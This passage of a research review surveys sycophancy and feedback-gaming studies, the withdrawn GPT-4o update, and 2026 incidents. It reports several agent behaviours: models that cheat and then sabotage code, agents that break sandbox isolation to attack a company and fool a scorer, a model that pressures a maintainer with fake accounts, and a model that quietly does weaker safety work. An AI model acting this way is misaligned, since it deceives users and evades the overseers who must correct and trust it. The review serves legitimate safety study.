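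Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, found the same pattern when models also wrote out their reasoning during training. They trained Llama 3 8B to comply with harmful requests, or to favor one side of a harmless choice, such as a safe option over a risky one. They gave it written principles that called for the opposite. In all five tasks, the models followed the principles less and distorted their meaning more as training went on. A model trained to prefer safe options found reasons to ignore a request for risky ones, and a model trained to prefer risky options did the reverse, so the distortion doesn't depend on the behavior being harmful.

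Part of this may come from the test itself. In the harmless tasks, Howe and Carroll instructed the model to name the answer it thought correct before working through the principles, which encourages it to rationalize. When they left this step out, self-justifying reasoning still usually increased, but less steadily. The reasoning also misled small monitoring models, which sometimes approved answers they had correctly flagged when shown the answers alone.

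### How much the simulation can show

The most obvious objection is that no real person took part. The simulated users liked harmful replies because they were instructed to. In the overspending sub-setting, for instance, the instructions described a vulnerable user who would like the chatbot to "affirm their decision to overspend". Williams and colleagues answer that they wanted to show that such behavior can emerge, not how common it is. They think the results matter if even a small share of real users would reward harmful replies.

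*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's assistant Claude to find those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions. Severe cases of each kind occurred in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations, and about 1 in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. In a separate set of conversations that users had rated, those with moderate or severe potential for distortion got a thumbs-up more often than average.

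This is evidence that users can approve of harmful replies, but not that training on approval caused those replies, since Sharma and colleagues only observed conversations. A person can also be vulnerable without rewarding harmful advice. If the targeted group did make up 1 in 300 conversations, and the model misbehaved in 90 percent of those, a random check of 100 conversations would miss the problem about 74 percent of the time.

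*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) describes an experiment that trained a chatbot on real user approval. The reward included a prediction of how likely users were to leave a "love" reaction on the chatbot's message. Real users then tried three versions of the chatbot, each on at least a million prompts. The more weight this prediction had in training, the more love reactions the chatbot received. The version with the highest weight also began to end conversations unnecessarily, perhaps because people respond warmly to a friendly goodbye. This is feedback gaming, though far milder than anything in the simulations.

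Another objection is that the experiments made vulnerability too easy to see. The versions with other clues largely address this, although the model did poorly when it had only a single, ambiguous message. A deployed assistant with a memory of past conversations would usually have more information about its users than these models had.

The short conversations are a more serious limit. Williams and colleagues tried conversations of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harmful behavior didn't increase much compared with one or two steps. They attribute this to their training method and expect better methods to make manipulation more effective over long conversations. That is plausible, but their experiments don't test it.

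Short conversations also give a user's preferences little opportunity to change. The therapy users wanted encouragement throughout, whereas Bob came to want conspiracy content only after seeing it. Williams and colleagues therefore chose the term "feedback gaming" over "feedback tampering", which suggests a deeper and more lasting change in the person. The models that talked users into a risk or out of a booking came closer to preference manipulation, since they changed what the users decided to do.

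### Tests on other models

*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. None of the models was newer than Llama 3, so the test is broader but doesn't cover current systems. Half the users were vulnerable, and the study measured how much more harmfully a model treated them than the other users.

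Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy talk (the correlation between size and exploitation was −0.84) but more in advice on risky acts (+0.81) and in politics (+0.72).

To find out why, Eshuijs and colleagues changed the advice setting step by step until it resembled therapy talk. Telling the model it was a therapist was enough to remove the link between model size and exploitation. The pattern from therapy talk appeared only after they also added notes about the user's vulnerability and removed differences in how the two kinds of users wrote. Larger models seem better at heeding an explicit warning that someone is vulnerable, but also better at detecting and exploiting an approval-seeking tone.

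In therapy conversations, two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training exploited users about as much as the smallest safety-trained models did, so size alone didn't protect users. This makes safety training look more useful than it did in Williams and colleagues' experiments, and the training method may explain the difference. Eshuijs and colleagues compared five replies to the same message, so a model could learn a harmful reply only if it was already fairly likely to write one. Williams and colleagues trained on the ten best-rated conversations out of 160. If two percent of users were vulnerable, about three of those 160 conversations would involve them, and if even one of these users got an encouraging reply and rated it highly, that conversation had a good chance of entering the training data. This may partly explain why such a small minority was enough to teach the model harmful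 behavior.

A model's behavior before training poorly predicted what it would learn. Three Qwen models showed no sign of exploitation before training on therapy talk, yet one of them ended up more exploitative than the two smallest models in the family. Most of the seven safety benchmarks that Eshuijs and colleagues checked also failed to predict exploitation. The exception was a sycophancy test, which predicted it well in the advice setting but not in therapy talk.

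Models could also earn high ratings safely, for example by asking the user questions. Training on approval therefore doesn't always lead to exploitation, even when exploitation would be rewarded. Eshuijs and colleagues leave open whether the effect of model size continues in the largest models.

### Whether training misled real evaluators

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested trained models on real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) usually trains a reward model to imitate people's judgments, then trains the language model to score well with it. The models answered questions about long stories and argued for their answers in one task, and wrote short programs in the other. The researchers hired 35 people to judge the answers, with three minutes for each, and 10 students to judge the programs, with ten minutes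 for each. The evaluators earned more for correct judgments.

For the story questions, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on judgments of similar arguments and one on general preferences between chatbot replies. For programs, they rewarded passing the two easiest tests.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval after training | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
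|---|---|---|---|
| Stories, specific reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Stories, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in every case, but accuracy barely improved. The trained models invented more convincing evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their programs were harder to read, and faulty ones often passed the tests that evaluators wrote. The evaluators hadn't become careless, since they spent slightly more time on the trained model's programs than on the original model's.

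Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of standard training practice. ICLR Blogposts' *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* disputes that. One of its authors, Micah Carroll, also co-led the experiments with simulated users and so had no obvious reason to want the result to fail. The critics found that the training code cut the stories so short that 86 to 88 percent of the questions became unanswerable. The reward models were not given the stories, so they could reward answers only for sounding right. In the critics' own run of the original code, the trained model answered with the same letter about 98 percent of the time.

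The critics then repeated the training with the general reward model, full stories, a newer language model and written reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent, and the original pattern of rising reward and falling accuracy did not recur. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance, but the pattern still didn't appear. The missing text explains why the model couldn't learn to answer correctly, but perhaps not all of the original result.

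This is a strong reason not to treat Wen and colleagues' figures as typical of ordinary training. But the critics reran only one of the three cases and didn't repeat the study with people. They also found less wrong with the programming task, where the code truncated roughly a third of the problems. Wen and colleagues replied that they deliberately withheld the story from the reward model, because real evaluators often can't check everything.

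The human results still show that when a reward model can't detect whether an answer is true, training can make models more persuasive and lead people to approve more of their mistakes. Users often can't tell whether an answer is true either, just as the simulated travelers couldn't see that their bookings had failed. The critics distinguish paid evaluators from users, and they accept that training on user feedback has already led a deployed system to mislead people.

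## The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind its chatbot ChatGPT, and withdrew the update within days because the new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI had trained the new version partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Most public information about the episode comes from two OpenAI documents, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (April 29) and *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (May 2).

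Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. Bloomberg reported that one user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness, which ChatGPT wrote, according to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article.

The two accounts explain fairly well how a sycophantic model got through OpenAI's checks. They don't establish that user ratings were the main cause, or that the model had learned to pursue approval. They contain no measurements of the update's effects on people, so evidence about those effects has to come from studies of other sycophantic assistants.

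### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI first trains a model to imitate good responses, then uses reinforcement learning with several reward signals, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The relative weight of these signals shapes how the model behaves.

The April update combined several changes, including ones meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and newer data. One change added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from ChatGPT users. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

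An invented example shows how changes that are harmless separately can add up. Suppose training scores each reply by

score = (1 − *w*) × main reward + *w* × user approval

An honest reply earns a main reward of 0.8 and an approval of 0.5, while a flattering one earns 0.6 and 0.9.

| Weight on approval, *w* | Honest reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.2 | 0.74 | 0.66 |
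| 0.4 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering reply scores higher once *w* exceeds one third. If *w* starts at 0.1 and three changes each raise it by 0.1, any one change brings it only to 0.2, and the honest reply still scores higher. All three together bring it to 0.4, so the flattering reply scores higher. The real changes were less uniform, since memory and newer data are not reward signals. Neither account gives the actual weights.

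Before the release, the results of OpenAI's usual offline tests generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new model in an A/B test seemed to like it. None of the release tests tracked sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off, but they didn't identify the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. OpenAI released the update because of the positive signals from users, and later called this the wrong decision.

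The A/B test was a poor check on the new reward because it measured much the same thing. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage, so a model trained to get more thumbs-up ratings would tend to do well on them. The release decision also worked like the outer loop in Krueger and colleagues' experiments, since OpenAI selected a version partly for how much its users approved of it. The expert testers judged by a different standard, but their objection was too vague to outweigh the A/B results.

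OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday, April 24, and finished the next day. By Sunday it knew that something was wrong. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the instructions that the model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI promised to treat behavior problems such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even if A/B tests look good. It also said it would test for sycophancy before releases, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and announce even small updates.

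In the first account, OpenAI also promised to give much more weight to users' long-term satisfaction. This should help if people eventually tire of flattery or notice that it has misled them. But it could also reward a model for making its users easier to satisfy, as in the example where a man learned from flattery to rate mediocre letters highly.

### What the accounts leave open

The first account says that OpenAI focused too much on short-term feedback, while the second attributes the shift toward sycophancy to a combination of changes and says only that user feedback "likely" amplified it. OpenAI also saw memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence that it did so broadly. To find the main cause, researchers would have to compare versions of the model trained with and without each change, and neither account reports such a comparison.

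The thumbs ratings may not have been entirely new either, since the first account describes learning from them as part of OpenAI's normal training. GPT-4o was also sycophantic before the update. Its November 2024 version had sided with people whom most human readers judged to be in the wrong, and researchers used it as a source of sycophantic replies for an experiment. The update therefore seems to have strengthened an existing tendency.

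Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes sycophancy as a pattern in which a model "single-mindedly pursue[s] human approval". OpenAI's accounts don't show that GPT-4o was pursuing approval or any other goal. Training could have made it more agreeable in every conversation, which would have earned more thumbs-up ratings without the model predicting anyone's reaction.

An experiment like Højmark and colleagues', which changed what a model believed about its grader, could help to distinguish such a habit from the pursuit of approval, but neither account reports one. OpenAI says the change to the system prompt mitigated much of the harm. That doesn't settle the question, because an instruction could override a habit or redirect a model that was pursuing approval.

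There is even less reason to think that the update taught GPT-4o to change what people want. A thumbs rating applies to a single response, so training on these ratings would do little to favor effects that appear weeks later. The usage figures in an A/B test could favor a version that makes people want to come back, but it is unclear from the accounts how much these figures mattered.

### Effects on people's judgment

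Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran the largest set of experiments on sycophantic advice about personal conflicts, reported in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*. They first measured how often 11 models endorsed what a user had done or planned to do. On 3,027 requests for advice, the models did so 48 percent more often than human advisers. The models also sided with the user in 51 percent of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong, and endorsed 47 percent of a collection of harmful or dishonest actions.

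The figures for advice and harmful actions exclude replies that took no explicit position. For a typical model, 885 of the 3,027 advice replies remained, so outright endorsement was less common than the percentages suggest. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern in the preprint of the same study when they classified the replies in other ways.

In three experiments, 2,405 people then received either sycophantic or disapproving replies about a conflict. The conflicts were imagined in two of the experiments. In the third, participants spent eight rounds discussing a real conflict of their own with GPT-4o, which the researchers had instructed to treat the participant's actions as either justified or unjustified. The table shows how much higher or lower people's answers were, on a 7-point scale, after sycophantic replies than after disapproving ones.

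| Question | Imagined conflict (804 people) | Imagined conflict (801 people) | Real conflict (800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Was I in the right? | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Am I willing to repair things? | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Was the response good? | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Would I come back for similar questions? | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

People preferred the replies that made them less willing to apologize or change. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50 percent apologized or admitted fault after a sycophantic reply, compared with 75 percent after a disapproving one. Participants called the sycophantic model objective or fair about as often as the disapproving one. In one experiment, participants who believed the reply came from an AI trusted it less than those who believed a person had written it, but it influenced them just as much.

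The main weakness of Cheng and colleagues' study is that it had no neutral condition. The differences between conditions combine the effect of being validated with the effect of being told one is wrong, so they don't show whether using an ordinary chatbot leaves people worse off than using none.

*AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) did include a group that received no AI advice. Its 1,510 participants each made ten decisions, such as how much to invest or how much money to give a stranger. They said which way they were leaning, and before some of the decisions they chatted with GPT-4o or GPT-5.2 for about three minutes. The chatbots were sycophantic, since 62 percent of the considerations they raised supported the participant's leaning. Even so, the chats brought people who leaned in opposite directions 0.22 standard deviations closer together. Conlon and Schwardmann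 also surveyed 249 researchers, 82 percent of whom had predicted the opposite.

A likely explanation is that the advice still contained useful information. In tasks with a correct answer, it made people more accurate by 0.12 standard deviations. When the researchers told the chatbot to be more supportive, the share of supporting considerations rose to 77 percent, and people's choices differed about as much as they did without advice. Sycophancy distorted the decisions, but at the chatbot's usual level of sycophancy, the useful information outweighed the distortion.

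These results show that a sycophantic assistant can improve someone's decisions, but they don't refute Cheng and colleagues' findings, because choosing an investment is very different from deciding whether to apologize to a friend. A sycophantic assistant can also make people more confident. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026), 105 people consulted a GPT model with its default behavior while testing a hypothesis about number sequences, and their confidence in the hypothesis rose by an average of 5.4 points, or 0.24 standard deviations.

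Effects that build up over time matter most for preference manipulation, but few studies have looked for them. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, ran a three-week experiment with 1,364 people. Those with an assistant discussed personal matters with it every other day. Users of a sycophantic assistant reported lower satisfaction with their real-world social interactions than users of a neutral one (5.51 versus 5.70 on a 7-point scale). They also became nearly as inclined to seek advice from the AI as from close friends and family, but they spent no less time with other people.

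This is modest evidence that preferences shifted, because people's inclination to ask the assistant for advice changed relative to their inclination to ask friends. The effects were small, about 0.2 standard deviations. The researchers had instructed the assistant to be sycophantic, so the experiment shows how sycophancy can affect people but does not show that any model learned it in order to have those effects.

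### How much sycophancy users want

Ibrahim and colleagues also let 500 people try unlabeled sycophantic, neutral and challenging assistants, and 54.6 percent chose to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging one were more likely to say it gave the most objective advice.

Conlon and Schwardmann's participants, on the other hand, rated the more sycophantic chatbot slightly lower than the ordinary one, by 0.07 points for usefulness and 0.03 points for enjoyment. The two results are compatible if people like the amount of validation that ordinary chatbots already provide but don't want much more.

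*Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (Naveed and Fain, 2026) found a similar pattern with GPT-5.4-mini. In two studies with about 200 people each, participants discussed policy questions with the model or got its feedback on emails they had written. They rated a version instructed to put accuracy before agreement as less respectful and less satisfying than the ordinary version. Versions instructed to be sycophantic did no better than the ordinary one. Final writing quality and the number of people who changed their opinions didn't differ significantly between versions.

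If this pattern holds generally, a company that relies on user ratings has little reason to make its models more sycophantic, but it would lose approval by making them less so. The GPT-4o update is a partial exception, because its test users seemed to like a model that OpenAI soon had to withdraw. A short trial can end before people notice the flattery and begin to distrust it.

### Conversations in which users ceded judgment

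Sharma and colleagues analyzed 1.5 million real-world conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential to distort a user's beliefs, values or actions, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software development.

Users usually invited this. Some asked Claude to decide whether they or their partners were in the wrong, and accepted its verdict. Others asked for complete messages to send to people they were dating, and returned after each reply for the next one. When Claude reinforced a false belief, it most often did so by validating what the user already thought, and rarely by inventing something.

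Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs of actual harm. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a false belief, and some acted on it by ending a relationship or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018 percent, users had taken actions that didn't reflect their own values, such as sending a message Claude had drafted and then regretting it. These figures are probably underestimates, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

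In the separate set of rated conversations, those in which users had adopted a false belief got more thumbs-up ratings than average, while those in which users had acted against their own values got far fewer. Developers can therefore use ratings to detect harm that users recognize, but training on them may reward harm that users don't notice.

Sharma and colleagues tested whether the reward models used in training favor replies that take over a user's judgment. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out such replies and generated 32 replies to each prompt. They then chose among the replies with a standard preference model, which Anthropic had trained to favor helpful, honest and harmless ones. This didn't make replies that take over a user's judgment much more or less common. The result is less alarming than the bias in the raw ratings, but the preference model didn't correct the problem.

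The rated conversations also suggest that the problem grew between late 2024 and late 2025, even among those on high-risk subjects. Sharma and colleagues can't tell whether Claude changed, people began confiding in it more, or different people began leaving ratings.

### How current models score

Sycophancy persists in newer models. Conlon and Schwardmann sent 60 standard messages from their experiment to 102 other models from 17 companies, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Fable 5.1 and Gemini 3.6 Flash. Every model raised, on average, more considerations for the option the user leaned towards than against it. About three quarters were less sycophantic than the ordinary chatbot in the experiment, but sycophancy has shown no significant trend in either direction since 2024. The messages concerned economic decisions, so a model could do well on them and still flatter people about their personal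 lives.

Sycophancy can also rise and fall between successive models from the same company. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) gives average sycophancy scores of 1.43 for Gemini 2.0, 1.83 for Gemini 2.5 and 1.48 for Gemini 3.0, where a higher score means more sycophancy. The rise and fall were statistically clear but small.

Other tests measure whether a model abandons a correct answer when a user objects. Some of these changes may reflect ordinary inconsistency rather than deference. To separate the two, *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) pairs each conversation with a control that differs only in what the user says. It covers eleven models, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra.

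Naveed and Fain challenged GPT-5.4-mini repeatedly on factual questions. With no special instructions, it was right 59.6 percent of the time. When they instructed it to put accuracy first and to change its position only for new evidence or a valid reason, the figure rose to 81.9 percent. Developers can therefore reduce this kind of sycophancy considerably with instructions alone, though user approval falls somewhat.

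## AI agents that acted outside their assigned task

OpenAI's accounts of the GPT-4o update don't establish whether the model was pursuing approval, and a few flattering replies would not have been enough to tell. An agent that works alone for hours or days leaves a much fuller record, often including its written reasoning, and has many more chances to do something nobody asked for. In 2026, hundreds of highly capable agents attacked a company's servers, another used false identities to pressure a software developer, and another did worse work on safety research without saying so.

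The evidence in these cases best supports the view that the agents were trying to succeed at their assigned task, using means that their instructions ruled out or their testers had not foreseen. The evidence that they had aims unrelated to the task is much weaker.

### Cheating that spread to other misconduct

*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes the most informative experiment, which came before these incidents. Reward hacking means earning a high score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, as the boat in CoastRunners did. The researchers taught a pretrained model about ways to cheat on coding tests, either through invented documents or through its instructions. They then trained it by reinforcement learning on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training, chosen because a model could cheat on them.

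The model learned to cheat, as expected. At about the same point in training, it also began to do worse on tests of other misconduct, although nobody had rewarded it for that. It cooperated with malicious users and reasoned about harmful goals. When the researchers asked about its goals, about half of its responses contained reasoning about hiding its real aims behind a harmless answer. When they had it work on the code of their own research project, it attempted sabotage 12 percent of the time, in ways that would have made cheating harder to detect.

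Ordinary safety training, based on chat-like conversations, only partly fixed the model's misbehavior. The model then behaved well in chats but still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Preventing the cheating and using more varied safety training both worked better.

The third remedy was to permit the cheating. The training instructions told the model that cheating was acceptable, a method MacDiarmid and colleagues call inoculation prompting. The model still cheated more than 99 percent of the time, but its other misconduct fell by 75 to 90 percent. They think the model has learned from human writing that people who cheat tend to do other bad things too, so learning to cheat against the rules also makes it more like such a person in other ways. On this explanation, learning to cheat with permission doesn't have that effect.

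The cheating earned the same reward with and without permission, yet the model learned different things from it. So what a model learns from a reward depends partly on what the rewarded behavior means in context. The experiment can't show how often this happens in ordinary training, since the researchers taught the model about the cheats and picked tasks that allowed them. It also isn't clear that the model acquired a goal. Helping criminals, sabotaging code and hiding its aims don't serve any single outcome, so they look more like a general change of character.

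### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability. Each agent had to break into a program through one specified weakness and bring back a piece of data, called a flag, as proof. According to the instructions, any other method would fail. The test's creators estimate that 30 to 40 percent of the programs can't be broken into that way, which made the task impossible for many agents.

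OpenAI meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, examines why. Two METR staff members spent six days at OpenAI with a researcher from Redwood Research. They had more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. About 95 percent of the agents were copies of an unreleased research model, and the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol.

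METR concluded that the agents carried out the attack mainly to find out how OpenAI would score their work, rather than to steal answers. One reason is that they already had the answers, having worked out within hours of making contact how to produce the flag for any task. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym and expected a scorer to read their transcripts and reject any flag they had obtained in the wrong way. They hoped that data on Hugging Face would help them deceive this scorer.

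OpenAI had not set up the scorer the agents expected, or any other check on how they obtained their flags, so the agents could have earned full marks by handing the flags in.

The other reason is what the agents wrote. METR had AI systems label the reasoning of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, and an agent could have several reasons.

| Reason for joining the attack | Agents out of 100 |
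|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of other agents' attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or passwords | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the program they had to break into | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

These labels can't establish the main motive, since nearly all the agents had both of the top two reasons. When the AI systems judged which reason came first for each agent, they chose the scorer for about 60 agents and solutions or records for about 30, but an agent might want those records to learn about the scorer.

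GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, produced the labels, and METR did not have time to check them carefully. The model tended to adopt the viewpoint of whichever agent it was reading about, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. The fact that the agents already had the flags is therefore better evidence of their motive than the labels are.

The agents' response to the imaginary scorer also helps to show what kind of motive they had. If they had a fixed habit of submitting any flag that works, they would have submitted theirs. Instead, they did days of extra work because of a false belief about the scorer. Højmark and colleagues similarly changed o3's behavior by changing its beliefs about its grader, but here the agents formed the belief themselves.

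At least 20 percent of the agents showed interest in altering the record of their actions, but they discussed cheating openly in their reasoning and didn't seem to worry that the scorer might read it. OpenAI tries not to train models on their reasoning, and METR suggests that the agents may have learned from this that scorers ignore it. If so, training had shaped the agents' model of the scorer as well as their behavior.

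The agents did not act only to raise their own scores. Some volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own attempts but give the others information. Many of these agents thought they had little to lose, because they had already seen their flag and expected the scorer to disqualify them. One agent, which still had a very large budget left, hesitated and then reasoned: "Our own utility maybe already near zero. Sacrifice rational." Another abandoned a planned experiment because the risk to its own score was too high. Many agents also shared discoveries that could not help their own attempts.

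An agent that cared only about its own reward would have had no reason to share. A researcher told METR that training had taught the agents to collaborate in certain situations, so the sharing may be a habit that carried over to a setting where OpenAI didn't want it. The investigation did not cover how the behavior arose in training. The evidence so far fits a mixture of score-seeking and cooperative habits better than it fits a single goal.

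The record contains little manipulation of people. The agents mostly tried to fool automatic checks, and they reasoned about evading human notice only rarely and weakly. One agent considered emailing the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. It asked the other agents for consent, and one of them vetoed the idea as social engineering, which means getting access by deceiving or pressuring people.

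The agents often recognized that they were acting outside their task, but such concerns seldom stopped the attack. One agent wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue." METR found three to six transcripts in which an agent considered alerting a person, and none in which an agent tried to.

### False accounts and a real maintainer

Later in July, Claude Mythos 5 did attempt social engineering, during a test in which the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had asked the Anthropic model to retrieve a flag from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards were off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the test that affected real people or organizations. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 such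 actions in 10 of 122 runs, 17 of them by Mythos 5. By these figures, only one of the other 79 runs included such an action.

In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer, the person who decides which changes the project accepts. *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the maintainer gave the model a warning, it replied that the warning wasn't fair. The attempt failed, and AISI knows of no harm from it.

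The fake accounts were deceptive because they misrepresented who was asking and how many people agreed. Mythos 5 needed one decision from the maintainer as a step toward the flag, and was not trying to change what the maintainer wanted in any lasting way. Nobody had rewarded Mythos 5 for this maintainer's approval, so the case shows that an agent may manipulate people even when its task has nothing to do with pleasing them.

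The agent might have thought that the maintainer was part of the test. In August, AISI's researchers were not yet sure when the agent had understood that its actions were real (Axios, *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing*, 2026). Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues reran the situation as a simulation (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026). Mythos 5 often reasoned that its targets were simulated, as it had in the original run, but the reasons it gave were invalid.

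In one version, the researchers told the model that the target was a real person with no connection to the test, but this did not lower the rate of attacks (summarized in AISI, 2026). Mythos 5 also attacked frequently in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar results in models from other companies, though the problem was worst in Mythos 5.

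If Mythos 5 had attacked because it thought no real person would suffer, telling it that the target was real should have changed its behavior. Its talk of simulation therefore looks more like an excuse than a reason, much as the models trained on simulated approval justified harmful advice as caring. But Mythos 5 may not have believed what it was told, since the replay really was a simulation and a test designer could easily write that a target is real. Its answers to direct questions are evidence against this but don't rule it out, because it could have been answering as part of the fiction.

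The replays are good evidence that information about harm had little influence on what the model did, but weaker evidence about what it believed. Järviniemi and colleagues advise evaluators to treat such conduct as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation, and this advice holds whatever the model believed.

Anthropic was similarly harsh, calling the conduct a severe form of dishonesty. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays, but they also said more often that they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. More replays of the same kind won't resolve this, because a model that recognizes tests would behave well in them whether its training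 had improved or it was only responding to being tested.

Neither investigation suggests that the agents had a goal beyond solving the challenge. According to Cyber Daily, AISI had accidentally set tasks with no apparent solution, and it thinks this pushed the models toward more transgressive methods. Its testers also hadn't told the models to avoid social engineering, because it wasn't clear that models with alignment training needed that instruction. ExploitGym's instructions explicitly stated the permitted method, so a lack of instruction is a weaker explanation for its agents' behavior.

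Such conduct seems rare across all of a company's testing. Claude models broke into real systems in four other incidents, after being wrongly told that they were in a simulation without internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of about 481 million transcripts from testing and training that found no further cases as severe. But few of those transcripts can have involved an agent with internet access and a task it couldn't complete. When AISI created that situation, Mythos 5 went beyond what it was allowed to do in about one run in five.

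### Weaker work on safety research

OpenAI's next major model, GPT-6 Astra, appeared to respect the limits of its tasks. OpenAI built a test based on the Hugging Face incident. In the test, a model faces a difficult or impossible task and could go beyond the target it has permission to attack. Without its production safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went beyond the target 48 percent of the time, while GPT-6 Astra never did.

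OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that staff had seen GPT-6 Astra abandon working solutions and invent obstacles during safety research. To measure this, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as safety research or as research to make models more capable. GPT-6 Astra completed about 10 percent of the graded items when the tasks were described as safety research and about 16 percent when they were described as capabilities research. GPT-5.6 Sol showed essentially no difference.

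This case is harder than the others to explain as score-seeking, because the model gave up points. The drop in its score was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work. Some of the tasks, such as teaching a model to evade the systems that monitor it, would trouble many people. The model's misconduct was doing the work badly without saying so, and OpenAI says that openly refusing many of the tasks would arguably have been right.

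The matched tasks are strong evidence that the description of the work affected the model's performance, but they don't show that GPT-6 Astra wanted safety research to fail. Its doubts might have caused the poor work, or both might come from a general reluctance that certain topics bring out. Changing the model's doubts while keeping the task the same would help distinguish these explanations. The gap grew during reinforcement learning, but OpenAI did not find the exact cause.

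### The case against reading goals into incidents

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025), a paper by researchers at AISI, warns against drawing conclusions about AI motives from striking stories. It compares research on AI "scheming", the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. One chimpanzee, Washoe, signed "water bird" on seeing a swan. Enthusiasm for the ape research collapsed after the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded every exchange with another chimpanzee, Nim, and found that trainers had been unconsciously prompting the signs. Nim may simply have kept signing until he got food or tickles.

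Summerfield and colleagues criticize studies of scheming for relying on anecdotes, lacking control conditions, using unclear theories, and attributing beliefs and desires to models without good grounds. One of their examples is the widely repeated story that GPT-4 hired a worker on TaskRabbit and lied to them by claiming to be blind. But a researcher had suggested using TaskRabbit and did the browsing, and the full exchange isn't public.

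They also object that a frightening cover story can make ordinary behavior look sinister. A model told both to finish a task at all costs and to shut itself down may sometimes keep working. In their view, a model choosing between two desserts to recommend would show the same inconsistency, and nobody would consider that a threat to humanity. They add that a model's behavior in a fictional scenario does not reveal its character, just as playing a gangster does not reveal an actor's.

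Summerfield and colleagues argue that even when the stakes are high, the importance of a claim shouldn't affect how one judges its truth, and that unreliable findings would damage the whole field. That seems right about what to believe, but it still allows precautions based on weaker evidence. For example, a company can improve the isolation of its test systems before it knows why an agent broke out.

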